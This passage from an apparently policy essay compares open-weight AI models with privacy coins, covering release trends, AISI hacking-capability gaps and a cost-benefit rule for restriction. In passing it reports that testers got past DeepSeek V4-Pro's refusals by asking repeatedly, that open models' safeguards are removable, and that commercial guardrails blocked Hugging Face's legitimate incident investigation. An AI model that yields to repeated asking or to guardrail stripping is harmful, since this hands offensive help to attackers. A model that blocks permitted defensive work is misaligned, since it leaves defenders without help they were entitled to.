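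Open-weight developers also rely on closed ones. Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026).

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reported that Alibaba and Z.ai were offering some leading models only on their own servers because they needed revenue. The title was premature, since Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 two months later and Moonshot then published those of K3.

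Pressure from the Chinese government may matter more. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, cites a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing overseas access to their best models, possibly by barring public release. In August, Webster thought Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The same month, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, described an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

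On October 1, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models would probably not remain free to download. Two weeks later, Beijing published draft export controls, which CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats as a sign of a possible shift.

In the United States, Meta resumed publishing weights in 2026 with Muse Spark Open, three days after releasing a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder. In both countries, developers will most likely keep their strongest models closed and publish the next tier down. If publication stopped altogether, criminals would still have the models already published, and volunteers could keep adapting them, but those models would become outdated while defenders got better ones.

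### Are open models a fringe at all?

Privacy coins are a small part of the cryptocurrency market, while open-weight models are a large part of the AI market, at least among programmers. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. Chinese open models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024, according to Lawfare, and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent closed ones and half both.

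OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so they overstate the open share of all AI use. They still show that open-weight models in general are too widely used to be treated as fringe.

The conjecture is about unrestricted models, a smaller group whose share of use nobody has measured. The line between these and ordinary open models is also unclear. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests on ordinary open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American testers later found that K3 helped with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and with offensive operations without pushback. For hacking, a standard download may therefore already be close to an unrestricted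 model.

### How far behind open models are

AISI measured the gap by finding which earlier closed models an open model matched. Its main test had 70 short hacking tasks, graded from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. In the simulated attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. These results are the basis for the estimate of four to seven months, compared with mostly six to ten months in 2025.

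AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not tune its setup for them. Its simulated networks also had no defenders. Timing is a bigger problem, because GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier, and in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen. If open models kept lagging by the same amount, they would have reached those abilities between August and November. AISI warns that its result cannot be used to predict this. In a July test, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the best American models, which suggests open models were not close then.

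Estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Mozilla calculates about 4.4 months from data on the length of tasks that models can handle. A Hugging Face report from the autumn gives a range of two to five months, according to *Open source*, from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI. Both organizations favor open models, though Mozilla's figure uses measurements by METR, an independent evaluator.

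The lag of a few months between closed and open-weight models helps only if defenders use it. AISI calls this lag preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Investigators had no such period to prepare for privacy coins, since Monero hid payments from the start.

### Many payments or one attack

Laundering consists of many payments, so a measure that stops a third of them removes roughly a third of the harm. The worst fear about AI is a single attack, such as one group using a model to make a virus. Partial measures can still reduce that risk, even though one success is enough. Suppose ten groups each have a 1 percent chance of carrying out such an attack. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 9.6 percent. If a restriction stops three of the groups, the chance falls to about 6.8 percent, a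 cut of nearly 30 percent.

Restrictions stop casual offenders more easily than determined ones. Suppose a restriction stops the 90 casual offenders in a group of 100 but not the 10 determined ones. If all 100 would launder the same amount of money, it prevents 90 percent of the harm, but if only the determined ones could build a weapon, it prevents none of the harm from weapons. The value of restricting open-weight models therefore depends largely on how much they help beginners. If a model enabled casual users to do serious harm, stopping them would be worthwhile.

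Rare harms also give governments little to learn from, even over many years. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a decade without one would still be about 90 percent likely.

Hacking has features of both cases. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack in July. Ransomware, like laundering, does its damage through many separate crimes, so officials can track the number of victims and respond. An attack on a power grid would be closer to the virus.

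### Safeguards that survive modification

Bitcoin's traceability is hard to remove because thousands of computers keep the same ledger and no user can edit it, whereas an open model's refusals depend on a file that the user can edit. A safeguard that survived such edits would make open models more like Bitcoin, because anyone could hold a copy and some protection would remain.

Nobody has a safeguard for open-weight models that works in general. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, although combining several could reduce the risk. Filtering the training data is still the most promising method, but it is poorly suited to preventing hacking because security staff need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

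Hedlin thinks American laboratories are well placed to develop guardrails that users cannot easily remove, but that depends on future research. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release in which a developer may open a model only as far as it has demonstrated safety. If the tests covered models with their refusals removed, few highly capable models would pass the hacking tests today, though more might pass the biology tests.

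### Coin Center's argument

Van Valkenburgh and colleagues at Coin Center see open AI, strong encryption and cryptocurrency as part of one fight over control points. They concede that these technologies will necessarily empower criminals as well as dissidents, but argue that concentrated power is more dangerous than a few criminal gangs. They therefore want governments to punish bad conduct after the fact rather than demand advance control over everyone's tools. They apply this argument to the developer protection in the CLARITY Act. They agree with a critic that accountability should follow power, and conclude that developers who cannot seize coins or stop payments should not answer for them. They argue that requiring a point of control would restore a power that the design had removed.

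Their main example is Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, after the July break-in. They use the term "friendly fire" for safety rules that restrict defenders but not attackers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models' guardrails blocked the company's investigation because it involved submitting real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. It says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that no stolen passwords or attack data left its systems. This is the company's own account, and its business depends on open models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) repeats the explanation and adds that Hugging Face was investigating the incident with OpenAI.

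Coin Center omits this sentence from the disclosure: "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." Hugging Face concluded more narrowly that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready on their own hardware before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further in an interview with Forlini, praising open models because people can use them without anyone's permission.

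The strongest reply to Coin Center is that a better check could fix the problem in its example. A provider could verify security teams in advance and let them submit malicious code, much as a bank clears a customer before a large transfer. That would have prevented the refusals, but the stolen passwords would still have left Hugging Face, so there is still some reason to use local models. However, the example does not show whether everyone needs the same access. GLM-5.2 was useful because it would examine attack code for whoever ran it, and AISI had rated it the most capable open model for hacking.

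The argument about concentrated power also has a gap. Anthropic worries that authoritarian states could use powerful AI against their own people or to gain military superiority, and points out that the most dangerous model may be one a state trains in secret for its army. Publishing weights does not prevent that, since such a state could keep its own best model secret and use the models others publish.

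Coin Center's Clipper Chip argument is more convincing, and it is stronger for AI than for money. Many criminals kept using traceable coins because those were easier to sell, but a hacker gains nothing from using the same model as millions of other people. Criminals still use closed models mainly because they are a few months ahead of open ones.

### What changes in the decision rule

Restriction is worthwhile when e × H is greater than C + V × (1 − s). For AI, e depends heavily on when the government acts. With the invented values from the first row of the earlier table (H = 100, V = 50, s = 0.5, C = 10), restriction is worthwhile only if e is above 0.35. A government might achieve that by stopping a developer before publication, but if it waits and can act only on hosting sites, e might be 0.1. With a coin, e can rise later, as each exchange that drops out leaves a thinner market. Stopping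 one AI developer also has limits, because another may publish an equivalent model a few months later, in which case the restriction only delays access by those months.

V, the value to lawful users, is much larger for open models than for privacy coins, since most of the developers Mozilla surveyed use open models. The share of that value that closed models can replace, s, is probably smaller than their quality suggests. AIAIAI.FYI lists GLM-5.2's output at $4.40 per million tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Fable 5, and a closed model cannot run on a hospital's own computers. Lawful users would therefore lose far more from a broad restriction on open weights than they did from the delisting of Monero. They would lose much less from a restriction aimed at a single dangerous ability.

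H, the harm the fringe does, also behaves differently for AI models. Improvements to Bitcoin do nothing to improve Monero, but advances in closed models tend to reach open models some months later, partly through distillation, and anyone can then remove the open models' safeguards. The mainstream may therefore draw harmful users away from the fringe while making those who stay more dangerous. If it drew away half of them and doubled the harm that each remaining user did, H would not change.
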